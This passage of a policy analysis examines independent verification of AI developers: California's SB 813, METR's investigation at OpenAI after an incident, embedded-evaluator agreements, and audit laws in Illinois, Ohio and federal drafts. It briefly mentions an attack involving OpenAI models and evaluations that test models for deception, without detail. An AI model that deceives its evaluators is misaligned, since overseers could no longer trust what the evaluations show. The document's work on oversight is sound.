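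Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the work on OpenAI's premises. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running AI models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits and that the investigators used them on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

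OpenAI also decided which dates were in scope. Its handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report, and METR accepted some of its suggested changes to emphasis and tone. METR could publicly describe the terms of the work, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except for removals noted in the report.

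These terms are good for an emergency investigation that no law required. The report contained much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, so the credits clearly did not stop METR from publishing unfavorable findings. But METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in next time. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

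METR's experience is the clearest evidence that a ban on result-based fees will not be enough, because METR had no fee to lose but could still lose access to models. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and labels each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement. METR needed no company's help for several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, but it worked with the developers on GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, which are not available for download. When a model can't be downloaded, an evaluator can risk offending the developer only if it is willing to do without inside access in the future, or if somebody else guarantees that access.

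### The laboratories' agreements with evaluators

METR can refuse company money because it has other funders. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few organizations could do the same, so a state program with many verifiers will probably have to include some that charge the developers they verify.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the terms on which METR's team works at the company. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the agreement, explained that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

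That last right lets readers judge how much to trust a report they can't see in full. SB 813's redaction rules cover only an IVO's annual reports to the state, not what the IVO may publish about a client.

Anthropic's definition of independence is also stricter than SB 813's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The bill's equivalent rule leaves out financial dependence.

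Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with that definition. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it has called for pooled or government funding. Stanciuc (2026) also pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no organization uses Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale than Accenture.

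Accenture, with revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, could easily survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small nonprofit might not. But Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its sales. A cap on the share of income from one developer would not address this conflict, so GovOps would need a separate rule about commercial ties.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also cover cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

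Two of the assessors have published details of their pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as deception.

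OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge but praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced the company to act. Both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

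A developer may have a good reason to keep a model's architecture secret, but it has a much weaker reason to hide that an evaluator asked for something and didn't get it. Under voluntary agreements, the developer can insist on secrecy about both, and an evaluator that objects can only decline the work.

### What GovOps could require

GovOps could start with disclosure, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is a useful model. Transluce took no money from AI companies in 2025, but 32 percent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted donations. Transluce publishes these figures, discloses free computing credits in the research that uses them, and bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest.

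Such donations might make an evaluator reluctant to upset its donors, even though the companies themselves gave nothing. SB 813's annual reports cover only changes in funding relevant to independence, so GovOps should ask for the original funding figures in the application and publish them.

The law also lets GovOps consider "contractual safeguards" for independence. GovOps could ask applicants to show that their standard contract lets them disclose who set the scope, what access the client refused and what the client redacted. The contract could also let a second IVO repeat a random sample of the tests and send GovOps both sets of results. This would add repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, and developers could still choose and pay their verifiers. However, GovOps would need money and a secure way to handle the data.

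Independence rules can be too strict. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that keeping industry out of the certifying bodies would deprive those bodies of practical knowledge. This concern is reasonable because many people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working at a company that builds one. A cooling-off period before someone evaluates a former employer would remove most of the conflict of interest without banning that person from the field.

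Random assignment and central payment would probably need a new law, because SB 813 leaves the choice of verifier to the company and gives GovOps no fund. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for assigning credit rating agencies to complex securities, but the commission never adopted one. California would face less resistance now than after verifiers and developers have built their businesses around choosing each other.

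## Whether developers will use a voluntary scheme

Under the signed law, hiring an IVO does not satisfy any legal duty or give a developer a defense in court. Fathom says companies would opt in for "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it." SB 813 offers a weak form of both, since the state will vouch for the verifier but not for the product, and an audit is only evidence in court. If developers hire IVOs, they will probably do so for reasons outside the statute.

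GovOps has not designated any IVOs yet, so there is no data on how many developers use them. The available evidence is about similar services that companies already buy and laws that may require them to buy more.

### Customers

Suppose the medical chatbot nonprofit becomes an IVO and charges $200,000 for an assessment. If a contract with a pharmacy chain would bring a chatbot developer $1 million in profit, the developer breaks even when the assessment raises its chance of winning the contract by 20 percentage points. An increase that large is plausible if the chain's buyers ask for a report, but much less plausible if they have never heard of IVOs.

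Many software companies buy a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls, because large customers expect one. AI developers have begun to get similar outside assessments. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. CIO Dive says enterprises may already seek independent testing of AI voluntarily, but gives no figure for how many do.

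The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with METR and other evaluators are better evidence that developers will accept outside scrutiny without a mandate. But each company chose its evaluators without needing a state designation and negotiated its own terms, so a developer can want verification without caring whether California has recognized the verifier.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect developers to use a voluntary scheme. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how voluntary disclosure can spread through a market. Suppose the developer of the safest chatbot publishes a good report. Customers then assume that each chatbot without a report is about as safe as the average of that group. The second-safest chatbot is safer than that average, so its developer publishes a report too. This continues until only the developer of the least safe chatbot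 has not published one.

The argument depends on reports being cheap and credible, and on customers knowing that a developer without a report could have gotten one. AI assessments are expensive, two IVOs may measure different things, and most customers will not know what a missing report means. Careful developers will therefore probably hire IVOs first, while developers with something to hide avoid them. A voluntary scheme could work well for the developers who use it without testing the products that most need it.

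### Insurers, government buyers and courts

An insurer could charge a chatbot developer less if a trusted verifier had tested the product, much as it might charge a building owner less for installing sprinklers. Insurers would also be good judges of verifiers, since an insurer that relies on a lenient report may have to pay if the product causes harm.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, already offers insurance for AI agents alongside audits against its own standard. But an insurer that writes a standard and chooses its own auditors does not need GovOps to designate any. A state designation would mainly help insurers that lack the staff to judge a testing firm themselves. These insurers cannot offer a discount for a designated IVO's report until GovOps designates an IVO.

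Public procurement is a more promising source of clients because the state controls it. California has tightened its oversight of AI vendors that want state contracts and requires them to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop. Its agencies have access to Anthropic's Claude, and the state has launched AskCA, an AI assistant for residents.

The conditions StateScoop lists do not include a report from an IVO, and SB 813 does not add that requirement. The state could still give vendors credit for an IVO's report when it compares bids. That would give IVOs paying clients without requiring every developer in California to be assessed.

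The prospect of a lawsuit is a weaker reason to hire an IVO, because a developer that mainly wants evidence for a jury can hire another auditor instead.

### Verifiers have to volunteer too

METR already has inside access to leading developers, large funding commitments and a strong reputation. If it applied for designation, it would have to submit annual reports and would risk suspension. In return, it would get a label that OpenAI and Anthropic did not ask for when they gave it access.

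An unknown testing firm has much more to gain, so the first applicants may be the organizations with the weakest reputations, which would make the label less attractive to the others. GovOps can reduce this problem by making the application easy for organizations that have already documented their work. The signed text helps by directing the agency, where practicable, to accept reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

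### The Illinois mandate

The most certain new demand for audits comes from Illinois, whose *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The act covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

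The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, followed it, and made the required disclosures about new models. The audit report must describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These requirements closely resemble SB 53's, so a company could use one framework for both states. Anyone in California could read the audit published under the Illinois law, so Californians may get much of the benefit of the audit requirement that their legislators removed from SB 53.

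Illinois does not license auditors. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. A California designation could help an auditor prove its competence, although Illinois does not require one.

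Whether IVOs can compete for the first Illinois audits depends on how quickly GovOps acts. If it meets the May 1, 2027 deadline in Newsom's order, it could designate IVOs before developers choose their auditors. If it takes until the statutory deadline of January 1, 2028 to write its criteria, the Illinois requirement will start before California has any IVOs. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the 2028 start as a chance for the field to build the necessary expertise over about a year and a half.

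Illinois alone will not create a large market for audits. If eight developers met both thresholds, for example, they would need eight audits a year. Accounting firms might win several, since the work involves checking records and controls more than testing models for dangerous abilities.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version with the same audit provisions as the signed act, capped the fine at $1 million for a first failure to have an audit and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that amount. Most developers will probably comply anyway, because openly breaking a safety law would damage their reputation.

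Illinois's May text gave developers no protection from lawsuits in exchange for the audit. It preserved people's existing rights and remedies but did not let them sue over violations of the act. The state thus requires an audit of each covered developer without offering the legal protection that SB 813's early supporters thought was needed to attract volunteers.

### Federal licenses for verifiers

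The Great American AI Act would go further than Illinois, with twice-yearly reviews by a licensed IVO. Its sponsors published the text as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, without formally introducing it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license the IVOs. Each IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Judging the framework is harder than an Illinois audit, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029 and allow it to collect fees.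 SB 813 does not give GovOps funding or allow it to collect fees.

California's March 2025 bill would have given developers legal protection. The federal draft would instead make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, and would not extend that immunity to developers.

There is a good case for protecting verifiers from lawsuits. A small nonprofit might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage if one mistake could leave the nonprofit liable for part of it. But an IVO that cannot be sued has one less reason to be careful, so CAISI would have to watch it closely and be willing to revoke its license. SB 813 has no comparable protection, which may discourage some applicants.

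The draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, probably including Illinois's audit requirement. SB 813 might remain in force because it does not regulate how anyone develops a model, but under the draft frontier developers would need a federally licensed IVO, whether or not California had approved it.

In July the draft's sponsors introduced a bill based on part of it, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50, the bill would require annual audits of whether large frontier developers follow their own frameworks, and would also require those with even higher revenue and spending to have a licensed IVO continually assess whether their frameworks are good enough. This resembles California's division between registered auditors and IVOs,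 except that the federal duties would be mandatory.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license the IVOs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Ohio, Connecticut and Virginia

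Ohio's House Bill 628 is the bill most similar to SB 813's May 2025 version. The state's Attorney General would license IVOs, and applicants would need a plan for verifying that the risks of AI products are under control. A new advisory council would help the Attorney General (Maisva 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*).

BillTrack50 reports that developers and deployers of a product verified by an IVO would receive a rebuttable presumption against liability. California's May 2025 version of the presumption covered only developers.

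An Ohio House committee heard the bill on March 3 and March 11, and a Fathom representative testified for it at the second hearing, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The committee had not sent it to the full House by May. The bill will die at the end of December unless the legislature passes it.

If Ohio passed HB 628, it would be a useful test of whether legal protection attracts developers. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law offers similar protection, but businesses do not have to enroll. They raise it as a defense after someone sues, so no state register shows how many companies changed their security practices to qualify.

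Connecticut's SB 5 is harder to compare. In its letter opposing SB 813, TechNet called SB 5 a pilot program but didn't explain who would approve verifiers or what participating companies would gain. The Transparency Coalition's October review, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, lists new laws in California, Illinois and Virginia but none in Connecticut.

Virginia's law directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

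The table compares the four most detailed designs.

| Measure | Is verification required? | Who approves the verifier? | Does the developer gain legal protection? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | GovOps | No; an audit is only evidence | Signed September 9, 2026; no IVOs yet |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No agency; the developer chooses a competent auditor | No | Signed July 6, 2026 |
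| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | CAISI | No; the immunity is for IVOs | Discussion draft; the related FRONTIER Act went to House committees in July |
| Ohio HB 628 | No | Attorney General | Yes, a rebuttable presumption | Had House committee hearings in March; no committee vote by May |

Ohio's bill offers developers legal protection to encourage them to volunteer, while Illinois and the federal draft make participation mandatory without offering that protection. SB 813 is unusual among the four measures because it neither requires developers to participate nor rewards them for doing so.

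### California's other audit bills

California could also create demand through laws on particular products. Two companion chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, included annual audits and would have let the Attorney General pass specified findings to other agencies or public prosecutors for enforcement.

AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions with serious consequences for people, would also have required developers to hire independent auditors. It was waiting for a vote on the Senate floor when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed all three bills on July 1. The review came two months before the session ended, so it doesn't show whether any of the audit requirements became law. They may not have, since the committee reports that SB 53 and SB 243 became law only after their audit requirements were removed.

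Even a successful chatbot bill might do little for IVOs. Its audits would check compliance with state law, work that AB 1405's registered auditors will do. A chatbot operator could hire an accounting firm that had never applied to become an IVO. If legislators want a mandate to bring clients to IVOs, they will have to name IVOs in the law or require an assessment that ordinary compliance auditors are not qualified to perform.

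### A foundation or a short list of unused verifiers

The Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 813, describes the state laws as a foundation for outside auditing of frontier models. On this view, it would not matter much that verifiers lacked clients in the first year or two, because GovOps would work out how to recognize a competent verifier and a later law could then require developers to hire one.

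The less hopeful view is that California will produce a list of verifiers that few companies hire. Illinois passed its mandate without a state list, and the federal proposals would create their own lists. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the August amendment confirming that no company has to hire an IVO, which does not suggest strong demand among its members.

Fathom itself does not rely on volunteers alone. Fathom applauded the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to use IVOs.

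The foundation view seems more likely to be right for frontier developers, because the advice to Newsom already favors required verification and both McNerney and Governor-elect Becerra want legislation. For ordinary products such as the pharmacy chatbot, the scheme seems more likely to produce a short list of verifiers with few clients until insurers, large customers or the state start asking for reports.

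The applications that GovOps receives in 2027 will be an early sign of whether developers will use the scheme. Developers may start to treat designation as a mark of quality if METR, Apollo Research or similar evaluators apply, but it will be hard to attract developers if the only applicants are firms with no record of testing AI.

The wording of any California mandate will matter as much as whether one passes. A law requiring an assessment by a designated IVO would depend on SB 813. If the law instead accepted any competent third party, as Illinois does, developers could ignore the designation.

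In 2028, the published Illinois audits should show whether developers chose California's IVOs voluntarily. Outside Illinois it will be harder to tell, because SB 813 does not require an IVO to name its clients in its annual report or state how many it has. GovOps should ask each IVO how many assessments it completed and how many of them a law or contract required. Otherwise the state could run the program for years without knowing whether developers were using it.
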